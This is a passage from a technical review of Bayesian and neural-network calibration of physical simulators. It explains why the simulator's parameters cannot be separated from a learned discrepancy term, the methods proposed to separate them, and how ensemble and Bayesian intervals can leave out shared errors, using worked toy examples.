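The interval is centred too low because friction only reduces the work, while a prior with mean zero treats gains and losses as equally likely. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) states more generally that conclusions about θ from Kennedy and O'Hagan's method are usually right only if the discrepancy averages zero and does not depend on the inputs. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only when they used more realistic prior knowledge of δ.

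### Why the data cannot determine θ

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any value of θ and define

δ_θ(x) = ζ(x) − η(x, θ)

Then η(x, θ) + δ_θ(x) = ζ(x) at every x, so each θ, paired with its own δ_θ, predicts the same measurements. Unlimited data would determine ζ throughout the measured range but could not distinguish between these pairs, so θ is not identifiable.

For the simple machine, these three values of β all reproduce reality exactly:

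| β | Simulator at x = 2 | Discrepancy at x = 2 | Simulator at x = 4 | Discrepancy at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.30 | −0.12 | 2.60 | −0.43 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.18 | 2.00 | +0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.58 | 1.20 | +0.97 |

The sums are 1.18 and 2.17 in every row. A negative β would work too, with a larger discrepancy.

If many pairs of θ and discrepancy fit equally well, the estimate depends on the prior. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model*, describe their earlier result that, for noise-free data and under certain conditions, the estimate approaches the θ with the smallest discrepancy, where the Gaussian process's correlation function determines how size is measured. The measure of size matters even in the simple machine. On the range from 0.1 to 4, minimizing the squared height of the discrepancy gives β = 0.566, while minimizing its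 squared slope gives 0.539. Smooth Gaussian processes give measures that include both height and slope, and changing the correlation function changes the estimate.

*General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) describes the aim of tuning as making the simulator "close" to the physical system in some sense, but Kennedy and O'Hagan's model does not specify what "close" means. In *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, Plumlee (2017) therefore objects that the standard method leaves the parameter undefined, which makes its posterior distribution broader than necessary. This criticism is fair if the goal is to find the best-fitting value. A physical parameter such as β, however, is clearly defined, and we instead lack information about friction.

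A slow simulator makes the problem worse because it has to be replaced by a surrogate, which is another function that can absorb error. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* warns that the discrepancy δ and a far-off value of the parameters θ can compensate for a poor surrogate. It describes cases where fitting all three together made the surrogate deviate from the simulator runs it was supposed to reproduce. Fitting the surrogate only to simulator runs prevents this, but θ and δ remain confounded.

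### The same problem with a neural network

Nothing in the proof depends on Gaussian processes. A neural network flexible enough to represent δ_θ for every θ has the same problem. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, expresses it through the training loss:

J(θ) = min over w of L(θ, w)

J(θ) is the lowest loss that any choice of network weights can reach with θ held fixed. If the network can compensate for every wrong θ, J is about equally low for every θ, so it has no clear minimum. This can happen even when θ would be identifiable from the simulator's own output. If the network receives that output as an input and produces the final prediction, it can learn a prediction that doesn't depend on the simulator at all.

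A network inside a differential equation can also compensate for a wrong parameter. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026), Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues consider a pendulum with damping and an external force. The known part of their model is the ideal pendulum, whose restoring term is ω² sin φ for an angle φ, and a network supplies the rest. If training arrives at a wrong frequency ω′, the network can add (ω² − ω′²) sin φ to the missing terms and leave the computed motion unchanged. Ye and colleagues conclude that a highly expressive network can make an otherwise identifiable physical part unidentifiable.

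Where the Gaussian process at least gives a wide interval for θ, ordinary network training returns one value. The simple machine shows where that value comes from. Let the "network" be a single weight w, so that the prediction is βx + wx, and train β and w together on plentiful data from 0.1 to 4. The slope of the loss is the same for both, so with equal step sizes they change by equal amounts until their sum is 0.566. If w starts at zero, the results are:

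| Starting β | Final β | Final w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| 0.65 | 0.608 | −0.042 |
| 1 | 0.783 | −0.217 |

All three runs fit equally well, so an engineer who trained only once would see no sign that other values of β fit too. Even repeated training would not reveal the problem if every run started from the same handbook value of β and from small random weights, because the estimates would agree closely. Two-stage training avoids the dependence on starting values only because it fixes β at the least-squares value, 0.566, before training the network.

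Penalizing the network does not necessarily help. According to Takeishi, the standard penalty on the size of the weights does little to improve the estimate of θ. A penalty on the size of the correction makes the answer unique in an additive model, but in the simple machine, a slight penalty on the average squared correction brings the estimate back to 0.566. Getting the true value requires further knowledge about the discrepancy.

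*Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer* (2025) argues that a discrepancy model with more adjustable parameters than there are measurements can leave the physical parameters undetermined, and that neural networks are especially prone to this because they have so many weights. It does not claim that having equal numbers of adjustable parameters and measurements guarantees a unique answer. Adding measurements won't make the answer unique if the network can represent every δ_θ, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

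Some hybrids avoid this problem because the neural network cannot reproduce the effect of changing the parameter. In *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, Loman and Baker (2025) found that, in models of chemical reaction networks, replacing part of the equations with a neural network sometimes has remarkably little effect on identifiability.

The bioreactor offers a simple case. Its network supplies the growth rate μ, which appears in both balances, dB/dt = μB and dG/dt = F − μB/Y. Substituting the first into the second removes μ:

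dG/dt = F − (dB/dt)/Y

If engineers measure the cells, the sugar and the feed over time, they can calculate the yield Y without knowing the growth rate, provided the balances are correct. Cell deaths that the equations leave out would bias the estimate of Y, just as friction biases β.

### Good predictions from a wrong parameter

Without a discrepancy term, the error in β carries over to the predicted output, so it matters even to an engineer who only needs to know the machine's output. Tuned to 91 points between 0.1 and 4, the simulator predicts 0.857 at x = 1.5, with a 95% interval for the true output from about 0.82 to 0.89. The real output is 0.907, above this interval. With the Gaussian-process discrepancy, O'Hagan finds the prediction at x = 1.5 is good and improves with more data, even though the estimate of β does not.

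The proof of non-identifiability also explains this success. For any fixed β, the discrepancy is a specific curve that measurements can determine within their range. The discrepancy is large when β = 0.30, but the sum of simulator and discrepancy is the same as when β = 0.65.

Tuo and Wu turned this idea into a theorem. For noise-free data, the error of the prediction is at most

C · h^ν · (the largest size of δ_θ over all permitted θ)

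Here C is a constant, and h is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest measurement. The exponent ν describes the smoothness of the assumed Gaussian process. As measurements fill the region, h and the error both go to zero, whichever permitted θ the fit produces.

The theorem requires that:

- the Gaussian process has a Matérn correlation function, a common family with adjustable smoothness, with ν at least 1;
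- the discrepancy is sufficiently smooth for every permitted θ;
- θ and the settings of the Gaussian process stay within fixed bounds;
- the measurements become dense throughout the region where predictions are needed;
- the simulator is fast enough to run directly, without a surrogate.

Tuo and Wu also treat noisy measurements at randomly chosen points. The prediction still approaches reality if the amount of smoothing suits the number of points, and the predicted variance approaches the noise variance. The intervals for new measurements therefore end up with the right width. Convergence can be slow. With ν = 1.5, ten times as many points reduce the typical error by a factor of about 2.5 with one input and about 2 with five.

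Tuning θ does not improve the rate of convergence, but Tuo and Wu argue that it can reduce the error by a constant factor, because a better-fitting simulator leaves a smaller discrepancy to learn. This is useful to a plant with a few dozen measurements, but such a plant has too little data to rely on the large-sample limit. Its engineers must also estimate Gaussian process settings that the theory mostly treats as known.

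The theorem does not cover neural networks trained by gradient descent, although they can also learn the discrepancy accurately where data are plentiful. For either kind of correction, the argument applies only inside the measured region, because the different pairs of θ and δ can disagree outside it.

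## How can the simulator's parameters be separated from the learned correction?

Measurements determine only the sum of the simulator and the discrepancy, and every value of θ can produce the same sum with a suitable discrepancy. To separate the two, engineers have to add information that the measurements lack, and the accuracy of the result is limited by the accuracy of that information. They can redefine θ, describe what the discrepancy looks like, prefer some networks to others, or collect a different kind of data.

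### Defining θ as the best-fitting value

One way out is to change the question. L2 calibration defines θ as the value that minimizes ∫(ζ(x) − η(x, θ))²dx, the squared distance between reality and the simulator over a chosen region. If a single value does this, enough data will find it. At the minimum, a small change in θ cannot reduce the distance, so the derivative is zero:

∫ (∂η/∂θ) · (ζ(x) − η(x, θ)) dx = 0

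The condition makes the second factor, the discrepancy, orthogonal to the simulator's sensitivity ∂η/∂θ, meaning their product integrates to zero over the region.

Plumlee builds this condition into Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. He starts with an ordinary Gaussian process for the discrepancy, with covariance r(x, x′), and removes the part that a small change in θ could imitate:

r_θ(x, x′) = r(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀH⁻¹h(x′)

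Here h(x) is the covariance between the discrepancy at x and the integral above, and H is the variance of that integral. Every curve drawn from the new process satisfies the condition, so the discrepancy can no longer tilt to make up for a wrong θ.

For the simple machine, the sensitivity is x, and the condition becomes ∫x(ζ(x) − βx)dx = 0. On the range from 0.1 to 4 this gives β = 0.566, the same value that least squares approaches. The remaining discrepancy is positive below about x = 3 and negative above it. Friction never adds work, so the true discrepancy is never positive and can't cancel in this way. At the true value, β = 0.65, the integral is −1.79. Plumlee's prior therefore rules out the true discrepancy, and with unlimited data the interval for β narrows to 0.566.

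Plumlee deliberately defines the parameter so that its value depends on reality, the simulator and the chosen measure of distance, whether or not it also has a physical meaning. In his example of a ball falling through air, the true gravitational acceleration is 10 and the initial velocity is −1, but a simulator without drag matches the first second of the fall better with values of 6 and −1.5.

The method does give a sensible interval for the quantity it defines. In the falling-ball example, reducing the measurement noise greatly reduced the spread among the plausible simulator curves, while under Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior the spread stayed large. The narrow interval is useful for a tuning parameter, but it could be badly misleading for a physical one, such as the resistance of deposits.

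A softer version limits the size of the discrepancy instead of requiring exact orthogonality. Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, do this for the binding energies of atomic nuclei with a scaled Gaussian process, a method from earlier work. They sum the squared discrepancy over evenly spread points and put a prior on the total that discourages large values. Their discrepancy depends on both the simulator's inputs and quantities the simulator computes along the way, such as physical properties of the nucleus. According to Li and Xiong, the estimate of θ from a scaled Gaussian process approaches the L2 value under suitable conditions. It therefore also misses the physical value if the real discrepancy is large and resembles the effect of changing θ.

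### Describing the discrepancy

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan kept the physical definition of β and used what an engineer would know about friction to constrain the discrepancy. A machine at rest loses no work, so the discrepancy is zero at x = 0. Losses are negligible for very small efforts, so its slope at x = 0 is also zero. Losses grow at larger efforts, so the slope there is negative.

The real curve is βx + δ(x), so if δ has zero slope at the origin, β is the slope of the real curve there. Unlimited data near x = 0 would determine β. If the measurements start further out, the estimate of β depends on the Gaussian process's assumption that the discrepancy is smooth between the origin and the data.

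Friction never adds work, and this alone implies that β is at least as large as every noise-free ratio of work to effort. Unlimited data at efforts from 0.1 to 4 would show that β is at least 0.647, and data from 2 to 6 would show that it is at least 0.591. These bounds exclude the corresponding least-squares values of 0.566 and 0.529.

A more specific assumption gives an estimate instead of a bound. If the engineer believes that the loss is roughly proportional to x² and fits βx + wx², the limit is 0.642 on the first range and 0.631 on the second. Both are close to the true value of 0.65, but they miss it slightly because the real loss is not exactly quadratic. An interval that keeps shrinking toward zero width would therefore eventually exclude the true value here too.

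The estimate of β will be wrong if the physical statements are wrong. Suppose another kind of friction takes 0.05 units of work per unit of effort, starting at zero effort. The real curve then has a slope of 0.60 at the origin, and the constrained method would estimate β as 0.60. We could not detect the mistake by measuring work and effort, because a lower β without this friction gives exactly the same curve.

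### Fixing the average discrepancy

Discrepancy decomposition asks for less detailed knowledge. Li and Xiong describe the original version, which they and colleagues published in 2026. It writes the discrepancy at any trial value θ as

δ(x, θ) = a(x) + b(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_p)

where θ_p is the true physical value. The function a(x) is the intrinsic discrepancy, and the second term is the parametric discrepancy, here assumed to be proportional to the error in θ. The analyst must supply the average of a(x) over some part of the measured range, with a different part for each parameter. Without better information, the default is zero.

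Li and Xiong's Bayesian extension adds a remainder, r(x, θ) = ‖θ − θ_p‖² ω(x, θ), for effects that are not proportional to the error in θ. Gaussian processes describe a, b and ω. The extension makes three assumptions:

- the analyst knows the average of a(x) over each chosen subregion, and the averages of b(x) are different enough to tell the parameters apart;
- at the true θ, the remainder is zero and so is its slope with respect to θ;
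- the remainder averages zero over each subregion, whatever the value of θ.

θ_p is then identifiable. If two values of θ_p both fit, averaging the two descriptions of the discrepancy over each subregion cancels everything except the average of b multiplied by the difference between the two values. Since the averages of b are enough to distinguish the parameters, this difference must be zero.

The result depends mostly on the first assumption. In the simple machine, assuming a zero average from 0.1 to 4 gives β = 0.575, hardly better than least squares. To get 0.65, the engineer would have to know that friction takes away 0.155 units of work on average, and knowing that would already solve most of the problem.

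Engineers can check the third assumption without measurements. Changing θ in the simulator does not change the real system, so the assumption requires the simulator's average output over each subregion to vary linearly with θ, which is not the case for many simulators.

Li and Xiong's results on simulated data look good. In their first test, the true θ is 2.5 and the default zero average is correct. With 11 measurements, the typical error was 0.49 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, 0.79 for L2 calibration, 0.06 for the original decomposition and 0.01 for the extension.

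But an error of 0.01 is smaller than the measurements can explain. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and even an analyst who knew the discrepancy exactly could only estimate θ to within about 0.05 from those 11 readings. A likely source of the extra precision is the simulator, which contains the term (θ − 5/2)², centred exactly on the true value. The extension searches for a θ around which the remainder is quadratic, so simulator runs alone may lead it to 2.5. In every simulated test, the true value is also the midpoint of the permitted range. Li and Xiong report that the extension stays accurate when the assumed average is wrong, but that test has the same two features. A test with the true value off-centre would be much more convincing.

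Li and Xiong's industrial test concerns mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make computer chips. Heat makes a mirror's layers diffuse into one another, so the mirror reflects less light. The simulator's two unknown parameters describe how well a barrier layer blocks diffusion and how strongly diffusion depends on temperature. They fitted five methods to samples heated to 400 degrees or less and predicted the reflectance of samples heated to between 400 and 500 degrees.

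| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Plumlee's orthogonal process | 0.023 | 60% |
| A Bayesian form of L2 calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Bayesian decomposition without the remainder | 0.028 | 100% |
| Bayesian decomposition with the remainder | 0.011 | 100% |

(The simulator's highest possible reflectance is 0.68.)

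The two methods designed to find the best-fitting value of θ gave concentrated distributions and the lowest coverage. This would happen if the distributions were concentrated around the wrong values. The extension had the smallest error, but its intervals were, if anything, too wide.

However, this tests prediction, and nobody knows the true parameters of these mirrors. Li and Xiong call it indirect evidence. They also altered the company's data for confidentiality. Their simulator is an exponential of an exponential in θ, so it does not satisfy the third assumption exactly. The result is a good reason to try the method on other equipment, but I don't take it as proof that the method finds physical values.

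### Starting from a trusted estimate

Engineers often have a reasonable value for θ already, from a handbook, a specification or a laboratory test. Myhill, Martinez and Russcher (2026), in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models*, build their method around such a best estimate θ⁰:

z = η(x, θ⁰ + κ(x)) + δ(x) + ε

The correction κ(x) can vary with the operating conditions. Both κ and δ are Gaussian processes with priors that pull them strongly towards zero, so the model stays at θ⁰ unless the data favour a change. Myhill and colleagues also remove from δ whatever a change in the parameters could produce, much as Plumlee does.

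In the simple machine example, the estimate of β depends heavily on θ⁰. Here the simplified discrepancy is δ(x) = ax, the prior standard deviation of a is 0.1, and unlimited data show that β + a = 0.566. If a handbook gives β as 0.65 ± 0.02 (one standard deviation), the data hardly move the estimate, which is 0.647 with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.69. If the handbook instead gives 0.55 ± 0.02, the data again hardly move the estimate, which is 0.551, and the 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.59 misses the true value.

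Myhill and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two parameters, a best estimate of 1 for each, and a discrepancy of cos(x). When the true values were constants, 1.5 and 1.75, the intervals contained them. But the typical error in the discrepancy was 1.3 times the discrepancy's full range, compared with 0.2 times for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. When the true parameters varied with x, the errors were 1.2 and 0.53 times the range, respectively. They attribute the near-perfect predictions of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method to overfitting, but overfitting does not explain why that method also recovered the discrepancy better. They chose the strength of the pull by searching more than 1,000 combinations of prior settings, and they acknowledge that the identifiability problem remains.

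### Penalizing the network

The methods described so far use Gaussian processes, whose priors can directly express knowledge about the discrepancy. Engineers who train a neural network usually add a penalty to the loss instead, to stop the network from compensating for a wrong θ or ignoring the simulator. Takeishi and Kalousis (2022), in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*, point out that the network cannot bypass the simulator if its output is an input to the simulator, since every prediction then passes through the physical equations.

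The most common penalty keeps the correction small:

minimize L(θ, w) + λ · (average of f_w(x)²)

For an additive correction and a small λ, this amounts to L2 calibration, which is why it returned the simple machine to 0.566.

In a differential equation, the penalty applies to the missing term in the rate of change. It can recover the physical value of θ if that term does not resemble the effect of changing θ. The damped pendulum is a favourable case because the missing damping is proportional to the velocity, while a wrong frequency adds a multiple of the sine of the angle. The product of these two terms changes sign as the pendulum swings out and back, so its average is nearly zero. The network's term is therefore smallest when the frequency is close to its true value. In Takeishi's test, the penalty reduced the error in the frequency from 0.020 to 0.0004.

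The Duffing oscillator, a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches, is a less favourable case. The simulator contains only the part of the force proportional to the displacement v, so the network has to supply both a term in v³ and the damping. Since v and v³ have the same sign, a wrong stiffness can cancel part of the cubic term and make the correction smaller. This probably explains why the penalty left an error of 0.187 in Takeishi's test, larger than the error left by a simple penalty on the network's weights.

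### Checking what a penalty prefers

Takeishi and Kalousis recommend looking at a penalty before trusting it. They give the network θ as an additional input and train it with many random values of θ from a plausible range:

minimize over w the average over θ of L(θ, w) + λR(θ, w)

Here R is the penalty, and λ can be very small or zero. The trained network can compensate for any θ in the range, so R can be plotted against θ without retraining. The penalty selects a value of θ if the plot has a clear minimum, but the fitted θ is close to arbitrary if the plot is flat.

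They illustrate this with data from sin x + cos x and a physical model a·sin(x + c). The small-correction penalty has its minimum at a = √2 and c = π/4, where the physical model reproduces the whole curve, leaving the network nothing to correct. If the physics contributes only sin x, and the cosine comes from something else, these values are wrong. A penalty on the correlation between the physical model and the network has many minima, so ordinary training would reach one of them more or less by chance.

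In a second example, two substances diffuse and react, but the simulator models only the diffusion. The small-correction penalty had a clear minimum, but not at the diffusion rates used to generate the data. Multiplying this penalty by the correlation penalty produced several minima, one of them near the true rates. Takeishi and Kalousis do not recommend the combination on this evidence, because engineers with real data would not know which minimum to choose.

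They also applied the check to measurements of algae and the microscopic animals that eat them. The penalty barely changed with the algae's growth rate, so they advise against interpreting the estimate of it. The check can reveal an undetermined parameter, but even a sharp minimum in the penalty may be at the wrong parameter value.

### Preferring networks that tolerate small changes

A small-correction penalty is hard to define when the network transforms the simulator's output, for example from an angle into an image. Takeishi's 2026 method works with any design. It assumes that the right θ leaves the network a simple task, while a wrong θ requires finely tuned weights. If so, a small change in the weights should do more damage when θ is wrong. The method therefore minimizes the worst loss near the current weights:

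minimize over θ and w: max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ, w + e)

At each training step, the program finds the small change e to the weights w that raises the loss most and calculates the gradient there. It then restores the original weights and uses that gradient to update both θ and w. It does not perturb θ, because a loss that barely changes with θ is the problem the method is meant to solve.

Takeishi compared the method with a penalty on the weights and a penalty based on the size of the correction. The table gives the average error in θ over five runs.

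| Test | Penalty on weights | Penalty on correction | Sharpness-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, measured angles | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Duffing oscillator | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Pendulum, images | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Wind tunnel, real data | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Light tunnel, real data (similarity to reference, 1 is best) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

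The sharpness-aware method did best in the last four tests but worst of the three in the first two. The penalty on weights worked well in the first two, although Takeishi considers it ineffective in general. For the wind and light tunnels, the "true" values are reference values from earlier work on the same equipment.

A more accurate θ can also come with worse predictions. In the first pendulum test, the penalty on the correction gave the best frequency estimate but raised the prediction error almost fivefold. Takeishi suggests then fixing θ and retraining the network without the penalty.

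The method fails when the loss is equally sensitive to small changes in the network's weights at right and wrong values of θ. In the simple machine with a single weight, the prediction is (β + w)x, so the highest loss at nearby weights depends only on β + w. Every β can reach the same minimum, and the method cannot single out 0.65. Takeishi acknowledges that, without assumptions about how the data arose, the method need not find the correct value.

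### Using a smaller network

Another option is to make the network only as flexible as the data can support. In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) write the network as an explicit formula inside the differential equations. They can then calculate how strongly the data constrain each weight, as they would for a physical parameter.

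They consider only networks with at least four observations per adjustable parameter. They fit these networks and rank them by prediction error, number of parameters and the width of the parameters' confidence intervals. They then remove weights that are both small and poorly determined, and refit the rest.

Their hybrid test uses an oscillator with two state variables. The equation for one is known, and a network with eight units supplies the other. Trained on a single experiment, the model reproduced the measurements, but the widest confidence interval was 881% of the parameter's value. Replacing half of the data with a second experiment from a different starting point reduced this to 278%, and removing weak weights reduced it to 84%. They fitted 33 parameters, which is exactly the number of weights in a network of this size, so there was no physical parameter to separate from the weights.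 The test therefore shows only that the weights became better determined.

The confidence intervals also assume that the network can represent the missing physics. If the network is too small, the fit shifts θ to compensate for the remaining error, as it shifts β when there is no correction.

### Collecting data that separate the two

The most dependable information often comes from changing θ while the discrepancy stays the same. The refinery engineer could record the oil temperature at several water flows, have the tubes cleaned, and repeat the measurements under the same conditions. Clean tubes have no deposits, so θ = 0, and on average

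z_before − z_after = η(x, θ) − η(x, 0)

The discrepancy cancels, so she can solve for the thermal resistance of the deposits without knowing anything about the uneven water flow. This fails if the deposits had partly blocked some tubes, because cleaning would then also change the water distribution, and she would attribute the effects of both changes to the thermal resistance.

Data from several units of the same design can also help separate the parameters from the correction. Suppose a factory has ten simple machines with different efficiencies β but the same friction losses. Comparing the machines shows how much their efficiencies differ, but not their overall level, because adding 0.1 to every β and subtracting 0.1x from the shared discrepancy changes no prediction. Knowing one machine's efficiency would determine the other nine. But if the friction losses differ, machines with greater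 losses will appear to have a lower β.

Engineers can also fit several simulators that contain the same parameter. This does not remove the basic problem, since each simulator can have its own discrepancy for every θ. It helps only if the discrepancies are unlikely to err in the same direction. In the simplified example with δ(x) = ax and a prior standard deviation of 0.05, one simulator gave a 95% interval for β from 0.47 to 0.66, which contained the true value of 0.65. With four simulators and independent priors, the interval would be half as wide. But if all four leave out the same friction, the estimate is still 0.566, and the narrower interval, from 0.52 to 0.61, misses the true value.

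Engineers can sometimes measure the simulator's part of the calculation directly. Takeishi mentions methods that use a small number of such measurements. For the bioreactor, a few laboratory measurements of the growth rate would show whether the network is supplying a real growth rate or compensating for a wrong yield, if the cells measured were under the same conditions as in the reactor.

Engineers may want to check whether there is a discrepancy before trying to separate θ from it. The number of readings this takes depends heavily on where they measure. Suppose the noise in the simple machine's readings has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the engineer wants the estimated curvature to be three standard errors from zero. She would need about 270 readings if she spread them evenly from 0.1 to 4, but only about 120 if she took about 85 at x = 1.6 and 34 at x = 4, because these two points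 make the change in efficiency easiest to detect against the noise. However, two points cannot show the shape of the discrepancy. If the losses rose and fell between them, the efficiency could be the same at both, and she would wrongly conclude that the simulator was right.

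## How are a hybrid model's intervals computed, and which errors do they leave out?

An engineer who only wants predictions may not need to separate θ from the correction, but she needs to know how far off a prediction could be. The common methods for computing an interval account for different errors, so intervals that look alike on a plot can mean different things.

### Where the errors come from

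Suppose the refinery engineer's hybrid model predicts an oil outlet temperature of 77.5 °C at a water flow of 3 kg/s. The prediction could be wrong because of:

- the simulator's parameters: the tuned deposit resistance is wrong, and the correction doesn't make up for it at this flow;
- the network's weights: another random start, or another set of readings, would have given a different correction;
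- the form of the correction: the network is too simple, too heavily penalized, or lacks an input such as the time since the last cleaning;
- sensor noise: the next reading will scatter by about half a degree;
- sensor bias: the thermometer always reads 1 °C high;
- uncertain inputs: the flow meter shows 3.0 kg/s when the flow is really 2.8;
- numerical error: the solver's grid or time steps are too coarse;
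- a change in the plant: someone has cleaned the tubes since the training data were collected.

A surrogate that replaces a simulator adds its own error. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, found that most nuclear studies using machine-learning surrogates ignored this error, especially when the surrogate was a neural network.

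Uncertain inputs can cause larger errors than sensor noise. At water flows between 2 and 4 kg/s, the hybrid's predicted temperature falls by about 4.5 °C for each extra kg/s. A flow error of 0.2 kg/s therefore shifts the prediction by about 0.9 °C, nearly twice the thermometer's scatter.

If engineers know how an input varies, they can run the model on many random values of it. Kersting and Kohler (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models*, do this for a spring damper dropped from a height of about 5 cm. They fit a surrogate to 500 simulator runs, correct it using 100 real drops, and run the corrected surrogate on 16 million random drop heights. The spread of the outputs describes the effect of drop height, but by itself it does not include any remaining error in the surrogate or the correction.

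Repeating a run on a finer grid can give an estimate of its numerical error. A learned correction can also compensate for this error, as long as the grid and time step stay the same.

### Adding up the variance

Most interval methods produce many versions of the model. Version i predicts a mean μᵢ(x) and a noise variance σᵢ²(x), and the total variance is

total variance = average of σᵢ²(x) + variance of μᵢ(x)

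The first term is usually called aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose five versions predict 77.1, 77.4, 77.5, 77.6 and 77.9 °C, each with a noise variance of 0.25. The variance of the means is 0.068, so the total is 0.318 and the standard deviation is 0.56 °C. The 95% interval is 77.5 ± 1.1 °C. Without the noise term it would be ± 0.5 °C, which is too narrow to cover a future reading 95% of the time.

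When a network supplies a quantity inside the simulator, that quantity's variance also has to be carried through the physical equations. *DiffHybrid-UQ* (Akhare, Luo and Wang, 2024) uses the unscented transformation, which runs the equations at a few selected values around the mean, then calculates the mean and variance of the results.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this procedure:

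1. Build a network with two outputs, a mean μ and a noise variance σ².
2. Train it to minimize the average of ½ ln σ² + (z − μ)²/(2σ²). A large error is costly when σ² is small, and the logarithm discourages making σ² large everywhere.
3. Repeat with new random starting weights and a new random order of the data. Five networks are the recommended default.
4. Combine the networks with the total-variance formula.

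For an additive correction, the networks train on the remaining error, z − η(x, θ̂), and the program adds the simulator's output back to each mean.

A common shortcut is to train ordinary networks on squared error and use only the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*. Critical heat flux is the heat flux at which boiling stops cooling a surface effectively. Their 20 networks correct the same established formula, and the reported uncertainty is the standard deviation of the 20 predictions, with no noise term. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already found, in a toy example, that this shortcut was inferior to learning the variance.

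The members can also have different values of θ. In *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024) draw starting values for θ and the weights from a prior and train both together. Some runs end in poor fits, so they keep only the runs whose likelihood is close to the best. They found that the choice of cutoff can greatly change the width of the intervals.

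The interval for β also depends on the starting values used in training. In the simple machine with prediction (β + w)x, training from β₀ and w₀ = 0 ends at β = 0.283 + β₀/2. If the values of β₀ have a standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted values of β have a standard deviation of 0.05, however many measurements there are. Doubling the spread of β₀ would double the interval for β, even with the same data.

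### Why a shared error does not appear in the spread

Write the prediction of member i as

ẑᵢ = truth + b + eᵢ

where b is an error common to all members and eᵢ is the member's own. The average prediction is truth + b + ē, so the spread is

(1/M) Σ(ẑᵢ − average)² = (1/M) Σ(eᵢ − ē)²

The shared error b cancels when the variance of the networks' means is computed. If the true temperature in the example above were 79.5 °C, all five predictions would be about 2 °C too low, but the variance would still be 0.068. Training 500 networks would give a more precise estimate of the spread but would not change b.

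An ensemble is especially likely to understate its error when its members share one base model with fixed θ. Each member computes η(x, θ̂) + f_wᵢ(x), and the first term is the same for all of them, so it adds nothing to the spread. The networks can learn to cancel the simulator's error where there are many measurements, but where there are few, a penalty that keeps corrections small pulls all the networks towards zero. The members then agree because they all return roughly the simulator's prediction, including its error. Giving each member its own plausible θ would add some of the missing uncertainty, but not the part that comes from the equations they all share.

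The members of an ensemble also share any random errors in the training data. The one-unit correction used earlier to illustrate training, w · max(0, 6 − q), has a single best weight, so every random start leads to w = 1 and the ensemble has no spread. If each of the four training temperatures were a single reading with a scatter of 0.5 °C, the standard error of w would be 0.5/√20 = 0.11. The ensemble would still have no spread, although the correction at 1 kg/s would be uncertain by about 0.6 °C.

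Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the same gap in ordinary neural-network regression, without a simulator. They generated 20 independent data sets and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across all the networks than within an ensemble trained on one data set, because such an ensemble captures only the effect of random training choices.

Training each member on a random resample of the data is meant to include this variation. But each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. Resampled ensembles still underestimated the variation in tests by Jiménez and colleagues.

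A shared error can still widen the total interval by raising the noise estimate. Where there are training data, the best-fitting noise variance is the average squared error, σ² + b², where σ is the scatter and b is the shared error. With a scatter of 0.5 °C and a shared error of 2 °C, the variance is 4.25 °C², a standard deviation of about 2.1 °C. The interval may then be wide enough, but it counts a correctable error as noise. Jiménez and colleagues saw this in a region where the curve was hard to learn and the data were almost noise-free. The ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty was high there and its epistemic uncertainty was low. The noise estimate misses the shared error if the network fits its training readings too closely, or if the error occurs only under conditions without data.

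*Position* recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for example on held-out data. A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), defends such estimates for classifiers whose spread meets a formal accuracy condition, but also proves that the spread of such a classifier cannot include bias. The two papers define bias differently, and neither offers a way to estimate it from the spread.

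### Bayesian neural networks fitted by variational inference

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The exact posterior distribution is too complicated to calculate, so variational inference looks for the best approximation q within a simple family. It maximizes

average over q of ln p(data | w) − KL(q, prior)

The first term rewards a good fit, and KL measures how far q has moved from the prior. In practice:

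1. Give every weight a mean and a standard deviation.
2. Draw random weights from these distributions and calculate the objective.
3. Adjust the means and standard deviations to raise it, and repeat.
4. To predict, draw many sets of weights and apply the total-variance formula.

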